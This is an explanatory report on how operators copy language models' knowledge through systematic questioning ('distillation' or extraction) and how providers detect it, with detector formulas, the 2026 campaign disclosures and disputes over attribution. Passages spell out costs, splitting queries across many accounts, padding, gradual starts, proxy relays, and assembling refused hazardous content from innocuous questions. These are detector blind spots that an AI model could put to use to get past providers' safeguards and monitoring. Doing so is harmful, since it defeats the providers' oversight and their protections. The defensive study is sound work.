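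A copy of general knowledge is unlikely to harm a provider much. A specialised provider has more to lose if its model contains information that is not in public sources. Gudibande and colleagues similarly argue that companies that add private training data to a freely available model are more vulnerable to imitation than companies with a much stronger underlying model.

The loss of safeguards is a separate harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's safeguards do not transfer to models that other laboratories distil from Claude. Gudibande and colleagues found that some of ChatGPT's safeguards did transfer: their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. These findings are compatible. A student can learn refusals if its training data contains them,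 but ten thousand answers about cheese contain none. The student's owner can also train the refusals away. Anyone can do the same to an open-weight model, so copying adds to this danger only if the student can do something harmful that open-weight models can't.

A store of collected answers has no safeguards either, but it contains only answers that the target's safeguards allowed. Facts that are harmless individually can still become hazardous together. GPTKB v1.5 records the religion of 81,675 people and the sexual orientation of 4,594. Ghosh and colleagues found that these were mainly people whose religion or orientation was relevant to their public role, such as bishops and activists, and that much of the information may come from public sources. Even so, in some countries a searchable list of gay people is more dangerous than the same facts scattered across thousands of biographies.

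The same argument applies to technical knowledge. An operator could ask hundreds of innocuous questions about a hazardous field and assemble the answers into something the target model would have refused to write. The collected answers are less useful if textbooks cover the field, because experts have already selected, ordered and checked the facts in them. The answers are also less reliable. If 80% of them are correct and errors are independent, a ten-step procedure built from them has an 11% chance of being correct at every step. The risk is greater when the facts are scattered across many specialised papers, because the collected answers then save the operator the work of finding and connecting them.

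Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to distillation copying general reasoning ability, which improves performance on almost every task. The company gives no figures and has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but the explanation is plausible because skills, unlike facts, generalise across subjects.

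The finding is therefore stronger evidence about campaigns that copy reasoning than about stores of facts. A provider also can't judge the danger of a student model from the topics in its training data. Textbooks and public databases are a poor baseline for this harm, because they contain facts but don't reason. The danger that distillation adds depends on how far the student surpasses the best open-weight models.

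## A single operator and the signals in one account's traffic

In the simplest version of the attack, one person or a small team opens one account, pays the normal price and works through a domain map until it is full. The operator has a limited budget and asks every question through that account, so the provider has a complete record in one place.

Neither price nor speed is much of an obstacle. If each question in the cheese map takes 50 tokens and each answer takes 100, the 10,000 slots need 500,000 input tokens and a million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the whole map would cost $0.55. The much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 is listed at $8 and $40, which brings the total to $44. Both prices halve for customers who submit requests in bulk and wait for the results. If Fable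 reasoned for 1,000 tokens before each answer, charged at the output price, the bill would rise from $44 to $444.

For one service level, Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a maximum of 4,000 requests a minute for either model, and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Haiku or 100,000 for Fable. At those limits, the operator could fill the map in two and a half minutes with Haiku or ten minutes with Fable. Typing one question a minute for eight hours a day would take three weeks, so almost any operator would use a script.

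The operator's main weakness is that the provider has a timestamped record of every question and answer. Because they all come from one account, the provider doesn't have to work out which accounts belong together. But a provider that checks its logs overnight may not find the copying until it is complete.

### What tiling looks like in a log

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that look harmless individually but arrive in huge numbers, share very similar structures and focus on a few areas. eSecurity Planet lists further signs from the US agencies' advice, including sudden jumps in usage and amounts unusual for the type of subscription. Both sources mainly concern campaigns to copy reasoning and coding, but systematic questioning across a domain should leave similar signs in an account's log.

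The most obvious signal is the template. The cheese operator's log repeats the same twenty questions 500 times, changing only the name of the cheese. The questions are also spread much more evenly than those of someone who is curious about cheese, with as many about an obscure cheese from one Alpine valley as about Brie.

Repeated questions may be a better clue. A cheese shop's website, for example, might pass customers' questions to the model. If 10,000 customers each picked one of the 10,000 slots at random, about 3,700 of their questions would repeat an earlier one. Real customers would repeat each other more often, because many would ask about the same few cheeses. If an account has sent 10,000 questions about cheese with hardly any repeats, its operator is probably working from a list.

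Tiling questions also lack the context of a real task. A cook might write that the shop has run out of Taleggio, that one guest is pregnant, and that dinner is in an hour. The operator asks only "Is Taleggio made from raw milk?", and the next question doesn't mention a dinner either.

A crawl would produce different traffic, because most of the names in its questions first appeared in the model's earlier answers. The provider has both the questions and the answers, so it could measure how often this happens.

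Timing is a weaker sign. An attacker's script can send questions at regular intervals all night, but so can any company's product built on the model. Customers who use the bulk discount submit thousands of requests at once, so there is no timing pattern to examine.

### Questions as points in space

A detector can use an encoder to compare questions. An encoder is a program that turns text into numbers, and the domain knowledge stealing attack uses one too. The numbers for each question, called its embedding, are the coordinates of a point in a space with a few hundred dimensions. The points for questions about the milk in Brie and the milk in Camembert are close together, and the point for a question about income tax is far from both.

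An account's questions form a cloud of points. The detector can measure the average distance between them, or divide the space into regions and count how many contain at least one point. It can also compare the cloud with one made from other customers' questions.

The shape that is suspicious depends on what the operator wants. Someone copying a general-purpose model across all subjects would leave points all over the space. The cheese operator's 10,000 points would all be packed into one small region. A home cook's points might fall in the same region, but there would be only a few dozen, mostly near famous cheeses. A detector that measures coverage of the whole space would therefore miss the cheese operator. To catch this kind of tiling, it would need to measure coverage within a domain, so the provider needs some sort of domain map too.

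### Earlier detectors

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that measures how much of a decision tree a user's questions have covered. A decision tree sorts cases into categories by a series of simple tests. Suppose one branch of an insurer's tree covers applicants aged 30 to 50 with incomes of $20,000 to $60,000. If a user asks about ages from 35 to 45 and incomes from $30,000 to $50,000, the questions span half of each range, so the monitor counts 25% of the branch as covered. It combines the branches into an overall percentage and warns the model's owner when this passes a threshold.

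The rectangle is a crude measure, since two questions at opposite corners of a branch would count as complete coverage. The monitor can at least calculate the total area because it has a list of the tree's branches, but a language model has no such list.

Kesarwani and colleagues also tried training a separate tree on each user's questions and answers to see how much the tree had learned. A language model provider could similarly train a separate student model on each customer's traffic. This would be far too expensive for a million accounts, but feasible for a few suspicious ones.

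*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes software that monitors one customer's queries to an image classifier. For each new image, the software finds the most similar earlier image that the classifier put in the same category and records the distance between the two. Once it has more than 100 distances, it tests whether they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Distances between ordinary queries roughly do. Attackers at the time made many of their images by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, so their distances clustered at a few values.

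PRADA detected two attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, the threshold that caught every attack also raised many false alarms when Juuti and colleagues simulated a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached. Later attacks used natural images from other collections, and *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for detecting them.

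Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, went back to coverage and added a penalty. They wanted to protect encoders, which some companies sell access to. Their software sorts the outputs each customer has received into buckets, so that similar outputs usually share a bucket. As a customer fills more of the buckets, the software adds more random noise to the outputs. If c is the share of buckets filled, the size of the noise is

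σ = λ((α/λ)^(c/β) − 1).

Here α is roughly the noise the provider wants at coverage β, and λ controls how sharply the curve rises. With α = 5, β = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, the noise is about 0.009 at 9% coverage, 0.2 at 45% and 5 at 90%. A customer with one narrow task hardly notices the noise, but someone copying the whole encoder gets increasingly useless outputs.

This depends on honest customers staying in a small part of the space. A company running a general-purpose public chatbot may cover most of it, while the cheese operator would cover very little and get almost no noise.

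### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, designed a detector for language models that needs no examples of attacks. It compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with benign traffic, the queries of ordinary customers:

1. The provider collects past benign queries and turns them into embeddings.
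2. The software draws 1,000 pairs of random batches from this collection and measures how much the two batches in each pair differ. It sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of these differences.
3. It compares each new window with 20 random benign batches of the same size and averages the results.
4. If the average is above the threshold, it flags the whole window, without picking out individual queries.

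The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a batch X of m points and a batch Y of n points, the squared MMD is estimated as

1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The function k measures the similarity of two points, and falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches. If two benign batches have an average similarity of 0.2 both within and between them, the result is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. If the incoming window contains only cheese questions, the average similarity within it might be 0.6, and its average similarity to the benign batch might be 0.15. The result is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5.

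Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and benign query sets. They compared it with six other methods, which they adapted to the same windows and embeddings:

- PRADA, using distances between text embeddings.
- SEAT, which measures the share of very similar pairs of queries.
- CAP, which measures coverage of the embedding space.
- DATE, which trains a model to recognise unusual text.
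- Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries are from the centre of the benign cloud, allowing for its shape.
- Pseudo-class energy, which scores queries by their distance from clusters of benign ones.

The table gives the percentage of windows that each method flagged, depending on how much of the window was attack traffic:

| Method | 0% (false alarms) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
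| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

MMD has by far the fewest false alarms and is the best or joint best at every level of attack traffic except 5%. Mahalanobis distance does better at 5%, but it flags one benign window in seven. When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA's original procedure to text, it flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams.

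A single operator who uses an account for nothing else belongs in the last column. A short window may also be enough to detect such traffic. With windows of 100 queries, the detector caught nearly all those that were at least half attack traffic, so it could in principle flag the cheese operator after 1% of the map was complete. Diluted attacks need much longer windows. On five of the pairs, when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, the detector caught only 1.2% of windows that held 100 queries, but 74.4% of those that held 1,500.

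The false alarm rate of 0.3% is surprisingly low, since a threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of benign windows. The averaging in step 3 probably explains the difference. The threshold comes from single comparisons, while each new window gets an average of 20, which varies less. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison instead of 20, the rate was 5.3%.

### How far these results apply to a single account

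Only one of the fourteen pairs closely resembles an epistemic distillation attack. It pairs medical questions from Li and colleagues' domain knowledge stealing attack with medical questions from real ChatGPT conversations, which serve as the benign traffic. Twelve of the others pair text from older attacks, mostly derived from Wikipedia, with material such as film reviews and news articles. On the medical pair, the detector flagged every window with at least 10% attack traffic and no benign windows. This is encouraging because the detector can't have relied on the broad subject alone when both sides were about medicine. But generated questions differ in style from what people type into a chatbot, and the detector may have responded to that.

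The benign windows are a bigger problem. Each one is a random sample of many people's pooled queries, so it resembles the pool almost by construction. Real accounts differ from average traffic for legitimate reasons. A veterinary clinic's 1,500 queries, for example, would mostly be about animals. The share of innocent accounts that the detector would flag could therefore be much higher than the 0.3%.

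Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested MMD on logs of real ChatGPT conversations, using a week of traffic from many users as each window. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 11.6%. Real traffic changes over time, and thresholds set on early weeks and never updated gave false alarms in 12% of later windows. These windows aren't single accounts either, but they do contain the habits and trends that random draws remove.

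The method also needs a clean collection of benign queries. Liu and colleagues report that if 5% of that collection is attack traffic, the false alarm rate rises to 62.7%, because ordinary windows look unusual by comparison. The detector also flags only 0.3% of windows with 5% attack traffic, because they closely match the contaminated collection.

### A thousand innocent accounts

When few accounts are extracting knowledge, even a very accurate detector flags mostly innocent ones. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are extracting knowledge. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 extracting accounts and 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent ones.

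In general, if p is the share of accounts that are extracting, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged account is guilty is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

In this example, 90 of the 1,090 flagged accounts, or about 8%, belong to operators. If an analyst spends half an hour on each flagged account, the review takes 545 hours, or about six hours for each operator the provider catches.

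| False positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Guilty accounts flagged | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 90 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Catching all 100 operators instead of 90 would raise the share of flagged accounts that belong to operators only from 8.3% to 9.1%, so the provider gains much more by reducing false positives. But a low false-positive rate is hard to demonstrate. A detector that raises no false alarms on n independent innocent accounts could still have a false-positive rate of about 3/n, so a provider would need to test about 30,000 such accounts without a false alarm to be confident that the rate is no higher than 0.01%.

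Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that security researchers still have no clear idea what counts as a low false alarm rate, and urges them to study false alarms as closely as real attacks.

A provider can raise the share of flagged accounts that are guilty by checking only accounts with enough traffic to fill a domain map. If 20,000 accounts qualify, including all 100 operators, the same detector flags 90 guilty accounts and only about 20 innocent ones. But heavy users are more likely to have unusual habits. If the false positive rate among them is 2%, the detector flags about 400 innocent accounts, and the guilty share drops back to 18%.

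Testing the same accounts again a week later removes false alarms that came from chance, but not those caused by a customer's ordinary work, such as a veterinary clinic's regular questions about animals.

### Who else asks like this

People who test models are the clearest case of harmless customers who resemble attackers. Khilar's detector looks for groups of accounts that share an unusual focus. When harmless customers ran GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, from 3 or 10 accounts, it flagged them in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it caught simulated distillation. For the much broader MMLU, the figure was only 2–7%. The detector seems to respond to customers concentrating on topics that few others ask about, whatever their reason. A hospital testing a model's knowledge of tropical medicine might therefore look much like someone copying that knowledge.

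Many test sets are public, so the provider can compare an account's questions with them. A tester also tends to rerun the same questions when a new model comes out, and often on several models in the same week. Neither clue helps much with a private test that the hospital wrote and runs only once.

Companies that build catalogues and search indexes use templates too. An online grocer might need the milk, country and rind of 3,000 cheeses, which is effectively the same as the operator's map. If the grocer includes each product's label in the prompt, the model is mostly reorganising text the grocer supplied. The share of prompts that contain their own answers would therefore distinguish the operator from this grocer, but not from one that has no labels and relies on the model's knowledge.

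Individual teachers are easier to recognise. A geography teacher who wants ten quiz questions on each of thirty countries produces an even, repetitive log, but stops at 300 questions and probably asks for wrong options as well as right ones. A company that makes quizzes for thousands of schools has no such limit.

Auditors may be the hardest to distinguish from an operator, since their requests can be identical. A careful operator would also ask the same question in several wordings, so doing this doesn't identify an auditor. The provider needs evidence from outside the traffic, such as a research agreement, a verified employer or a published plan for the study.

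The provider can also ask the customer to explain the traffic. An operator can lie, but an honest customer gets a chance to respond before losing access. Liu and colleagues recommend human review before any enforcement and a clear way to appeal, and Khilar likewise treats an alarm as a reason for review, not as proof. Review can still intrude on innocent customers' privacy. With a thousand false alarms, someone at the provider may read a thousand customers' questions, and in a domain like medicine some of those will be about the customers themselves.

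## Coordinated actors and the detection of many linked accounts

An operator with many accounts can divide the domain map among them. The cheese map has 10,000 slots, so 500 accounts would need to ask only 20 questions each, and each account could ask about a single cheese. An ordinary user planning a menu might ask 20 questions about Taleggio in one evening. The operator can then pool the answers into the same database that a single account would have collected.

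Limits on each account do little to stop an attack spread across many accounts. A cap of 1,000 questions a day would make the attack take ten days from a single account, but none of the 500 accounts would come near the cap. Detectors that study one account at a time also have too little data, because no account asks enough questions to fill even a short window of 100. Checking only heavy users spares many innocent customers when the attacker uses a single account, but it would miss all 500 accounts here.

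The provider could analyse everyone's traffic together, but the copying would be a tiny part of it. If customers send 100 million questions a week, the operator's 10,000 are 0.01% of the total, while the MMD detector needed a share of about 10% to work reliably. Sorting the traffic by subject would help. If other customers asked 90,000 questions about cheese that week, the operator's share of the cheese questions would be 10%. Even then, the provider would learn from an alarm only that something was wrong with the week's cheese questions, and would have to work out which accounts belong together before it could act.

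### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it reported further campaigns, including one by Alibaba that was the largest it had measured. The table gives Anthropic's figures and what it believes each company wanted. "Agentic" work means carrying out a multi-step task with tools such as a code editor.

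| Company | Reported | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September | over 151 million | Reasoning in software engineering and long agentic tasks |
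| Moonshot AI | September | over 23 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, cybersecurity skills |
| Xiaomi | September | over 400,000 | Coding sessions and conversations to train on |

Most of this traffic came through proxy networks, which use many accounts to pass requests to a model while hiding who sent them. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool.

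Much of the effort, including the campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, went into extracting the hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. Google has also reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its model Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

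The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They recommended that US companies watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommended altering the answers given to suspected copiers and comparing records with cloud platforms and resellers. Comparing records matters because an operator can buy access to the same model in several places, so each company may see only some of the questions.

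### Did any of them tile a domain?

None of these disclosures describes anyone systematically questioning a model to collect the facts of a domain. The advisory comes closest. It states that DeepSeek targeted "specific knowledge domains" and lists "legal specialization optimization" first among the things DeepSeek collected. That could include legal facts, but it could also mean examples of legal drafting or argument. Other items on the list, such as creative writing and coaching, are skills.

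Some of the traffic was far from a systematic survey of a domain. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and kept at least some of the answers. Because the customers chose the questions, popular subjects would have come up repeatedly and obscure ones would have been missed. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. A buyer of such records doesn't choose the questions either, and the purchase doesn't appear in the provider's logs.

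The campaigns show that some operators have far more capacity than copying facts requires. The cheese map would take less than one question per account if spread across 24,000 accounts, and 151 million exchanges would be enough for about 15,000 such maps. But the detection of these campaigns is weak evidence that providers would catch one that copies facts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account, which a simple volume check could flag. The evidence also leaves out any campaigns that providers failed to detect.

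### Disputed attributions

Linking accounts doesn't establish who runs them. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so shared accounts may reveal a proxy network rather than the company behind a particular request.

Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. For example, metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the campaign attributed to MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of the release of a new Claude model. Anthropic published only a summary of this evidence, not the records, so outsiders can't check it.

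OpenAI published less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was not sure that all the activity was related. CyberScoop points out that the announcement gives no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. OpenAI told the outlet that it was withholding further information for security reasons. The concern is reasonable because published evidence also shows operators what to hide, but the public cannot check the attribution without it.

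The joint advisory's dates for DeepSeek's collection and its list of targets can't both be right. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists the models each company targeted. It dates DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the listed targets include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had already come out early that year. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but that would still be after the period the advisory gives.

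The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on an April White House memo that accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. eSecurity Planet reported that China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory by saying that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's claims, but its article includes no reply.

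The ministry has a point about distillation, and the advisory doesn't always separate copying from ordinary use. Its entry on MiniMax mentions that the company used Anthropic's coding tool to write internal software, as many companies do. The models it lists for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on. The Decoder makes a different criticism when it introduces Google's and OpenAI's complaints of data theft with "yes, you read that right", alluding to the fact that AI companies have themselves trained on a great deal of other people's writing without asking.

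The case against the accused companies is stronger on how they got access. Anthropic describes false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access credentials. If that account is accurate, this is fraud whatever one thinks of distillation, and it has victims other than the provider. For example, customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek sent confidential material to what they thought was a Chinese model, and the material went to Claude.

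### What links one account to another

The most direct links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, internet address or device, are outside the text of the questions. These links are easy to explain to a reviewer, but honest customers may also share an address, for example on a university network, and an attacker can use a proxy network to give accounts different addresses.

Shared templates are another sign. In Anthropic's example, variations of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The cheese operator's 500 accounts would similarly share twenty sentence patterns. Timing can also link accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested "load balancing", or spreading work evenly across accounts.

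Dividing the map among accounts leaves another sign, because no two accounts ever ask the same question. Suppose 500 independent people each ask 20 questions, chosen at random from the 10,000 slots. Any two of them will share 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 questions on average. Across all 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, that makes about 4,990 shared questions. Real people would share more, because many would ask about Brie.

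A single pair of accounts tells the provider almost nothing, since about 96% of independent pairs share no questions either. The evidence builds quickly with the size of the group:

| Accounts | Pairs | Shared questions expected | Chance of none if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 20 | 190 | 7.6 | 0.05% |

However, this test is better for confirming a suspected group than for finding one. Among a thousand innocent users interested in cheese, software searching for users whose questions never overlap could easily pick out dozens. The provider therefore has to choose the group on other grounds.

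### What the questions alone can reveal

Khilar's October 2026 study of query monitoring examines what a provider can learn from the questions when payment and network records don't link any accounts. The study uses real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and treats each internet address as an account. Khilar designed the monitor using 56 weeks of conversations, then fixed the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks. In each test, 50 accounts with a shared purpose replaced ordinary ones. Together they sent about 1,640 questions a week, or 33 each, so none stood out by volume.

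The most robust version of the monitor works like this:

1. The software combines the embeddings of an account's questions into one fingerprint, ρ.
2. The software compares the fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks. For an account with n questions, the deviation is y = S^(−1/2)(ρ − nμ)/√n. Here μ is the average contribution of one ordinary question, and S records how much ordinary questions vary in each direction.
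3. After removing any shift common to the whole week, it compares every pair of accounts, a and b, using the cosine of the angle between their deviations, (y_a · y_b)/(|y_a| |y_b|). The result is 1 if they deviate in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated.
4. It picks out the group of accounts whose deviations agree most.
5. It scores how concentrated that group's questions are, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than in almost all earlier weeks.

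Step 3 ignores the size of each deviation. An account that asks only about cheese deviates more than one that asks about it occasionally, but in a similar direction, so the monitor can still match them. Khilar's first version took size into account, and it often picked out individual customers with one strong interest.

The score in step 5 is log C_broad − log C_fine, where C_broad measures how closely the group keeps to one topic and C_fine measures how often its questions are nearly identical. Ordinary groups often paste the same text, which lowers their score. A group scores high when its accounts share a topic without repeating each other's questions, as they should if they have divided a map of the domain among themselves.

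Khilar designed the score to detect machine-generated questions with the duplicates removed. It caught human-written maths problems even more often, so Khilar concluded that it works for a different reason. However, the human-written problems came from a test set with few repeats, so the score could still be partly detecting a lack of duplicates.

### The barrier of ordinary coordination

Ordinary users also coordinate. Khilar's main argument is that a provider can detect a campaign only when it looks more unusual than every innocent group active in the same week. If an innocent group behaves exactly as the campaign does, the provider can't flag the campaign without also flagging that group.

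The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor would flag the campaign with probability d. It must flag the innocent group with probability d as well, so its false alarm rate is at least πd. If the provider tolerates a rate of at most α, then

d ≤ α/π.

Suppose that in one week out of four, a group of legitimate users asks questions that match the campaign's. A monitor that uses only the questions would flag that group as often as it flags the campaign, so if false alarms are limited to 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 4% of the time.

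The table shows the percentage of weeks with an alarm in the final test, for the first version and for the one that compares directions:

| Traffic | First version | Comparing directions |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Maths questions from a dataset | 86 | 100 |
| The same, half padding | 0 | 57 |
| Least detectable campaign in theory | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless maths test run from 10 accounts | 87 | 100 |

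Padding is the ordinary questions an attacker mixes in with the useful ones. Harmless maths tests set off the alarm about as often as campaigns did, as in the earlier weeks.

Detection also depends on the topic of the questions. In the earlier weeks, the first version caught 93% of campaigns that used maths questions but only 1% of those that used Alpaca, a collection of instructions on many subjects. An operator who systematically asked about cheese would therefore be more likely to be caught than one who spread the same number of questions over all human knowledge.

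These figures come from small groups. The 50 linked accounts made up 14–50% of those the monitor examined each week. In a service with 100,000 active accounts, they would make up 0.05%, and Khilar found no usable detector for shares of 2.5% or less. The linked accounts still scored above the alarm threshold in large populations, but the software no longer identified them. The study also excludes accounts that ask fewer than ten questions in a week, and the accounts in a factual campaign could easily ask fewer than that.

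The period covered by the data also limits the conclusions. Khilar ran 960 checks without a false alarm in one experiment, but they came from only 24 different weeks, and checks from the same week are not independent. If each week counts as one independent trial, the 3/n calculation used for single accounts gives an upper limit of about 12% on the false-alarm rate. Coordination among innocent accounts also changes over time. The study's measure of it, set at 1 for shuffled traffic, rose from 1.14 in the first period to 2.22 in the second.

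Khilar lists several other ways to evade detection, including sacrificial accounts, a gradual start and relaying. Comparing directions still worked against sacrificial accounts, but a gradual start cut its detection rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar didn't simulate relays like Moonshot's, and argues that a monitor that sees only questions couldn't detect a relay whose traffic matched its users' traffic.

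When the monitor raises an alarm, its list of accounts is accurate but incomplete, so the rest of the campaign's accounts have to be found in some other way. In the earlier weeks, 94–100% of the accounts that the first version named belonged to the campaign, but it named only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts.

### The price of staying hidden

A campaign that avoids detection may also learn less. Khilar trained a very small student model on 3,000 questions and answers from each type of campaign and tested it on school maths. The student started at 3.5% and gained:

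- 10.4 points from the plain maths campaign.
- 7.6 points when half the questions were padding.
- 4.4 points from the most useful campaign that escaped every detector.
- 2.2 points from the least detectable campaign.

Hiding completely therefore reduced the gain by at least 58%. A different student, which already had some mathematical skill, gained 9.8 points from the first 100 questions and nothing more from the next 800. Padding made no difference to it. The experiment used one maths test and two runs of each campaign, so its exact percentages may not apply to other tasks.

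They probably don't carry over to facts. Khilar keeps the number of questions fixed, so each padding question replaces a useful one, but an operator copying facts can ask more questions. If half of them are padding, the cheese map takes 20,000 questions instead of 10,000, but the finished store is the same. Since the map could cost as little as $0.55, the extra expense is trivial.

Hiding from an ideal monitor is much more expensive. If ordinary users devote a share p of their questions to the domain, a group sending n questions can include pn useful ones without standing out. Khilar calculates that it can add only about

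√(2p(1−p) n ln(1/α))

more. For maths, p was 1.48%. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 questions a week, n is 19,680, which allows 291 useful questions plus 51. If cheese were equally popular, filling 10,000 slots at this pace would take about 656,000 questions and more than seven years. This assumes that the provider already knows which accounts to watch, so it is a limit on what the operator can do in the worst case and not a forecast.

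A weaker monitor can partly compensate by collecting evidence over time. If each week of traffic provides evidence D, measured as the statistical distance between weeks with and without the campaign, the best test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks, which is about nine weeks for α = 1% and D = 0.5. A company that distils reasoning skills for months may still be active by then, but someone copying a single domain will probably have finished.

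### What the timing reveals

The software that runs a campaign must decide which account sends each question. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, calls this software the dispatcher and tries to recognise it from when each request arrives and when its answer is complete, without using the content of the questions.

Suppose eight copies of a script share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a question, waits for the answer, and sends the next question from another account. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the total number of busy accounts stays close to eight. With 40 independent customers, the total would rise and fall much more.

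The test compares these two kinds of variation. If Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress and N is the total for the group, then

R = Var(N) / Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ).

For independent accounts, R is about 1. If workers are busy a fraction p of the time and choose among M accounts at random, R should be (1 − p)/(1 − p/M), which is about 0.2 for p = 0.8 and M = 40. In one live test on a small model, R was 0.10 for 40 accounts under a random dispatcher and 1.11 for 40 simulated ordinary users.

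The same records can show how many workers there are. If the group sends two requests a second and each worker takes four seconds to get an answer and start again, there must be 2 × 4 = 8 workers. When a dispatcher goes through its accounts in a fixed order, neighboring accounts on its list tend to be busy at the same time. In a later live test, Khilar's software used this pattern to recover all 40 accounts of one such group in the correct order.

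The most useful application starts with a few accounts the provider already has good reason to suspect. The software looks for other accounts that are busy when the suspects are idle, or that start a request just after a suspect's answer ends. To choose between such measures, it hides each known suspect in turn and checks which measure is best at finding it. The question monitor complements this method because it produces a short, accurate list of suspects.

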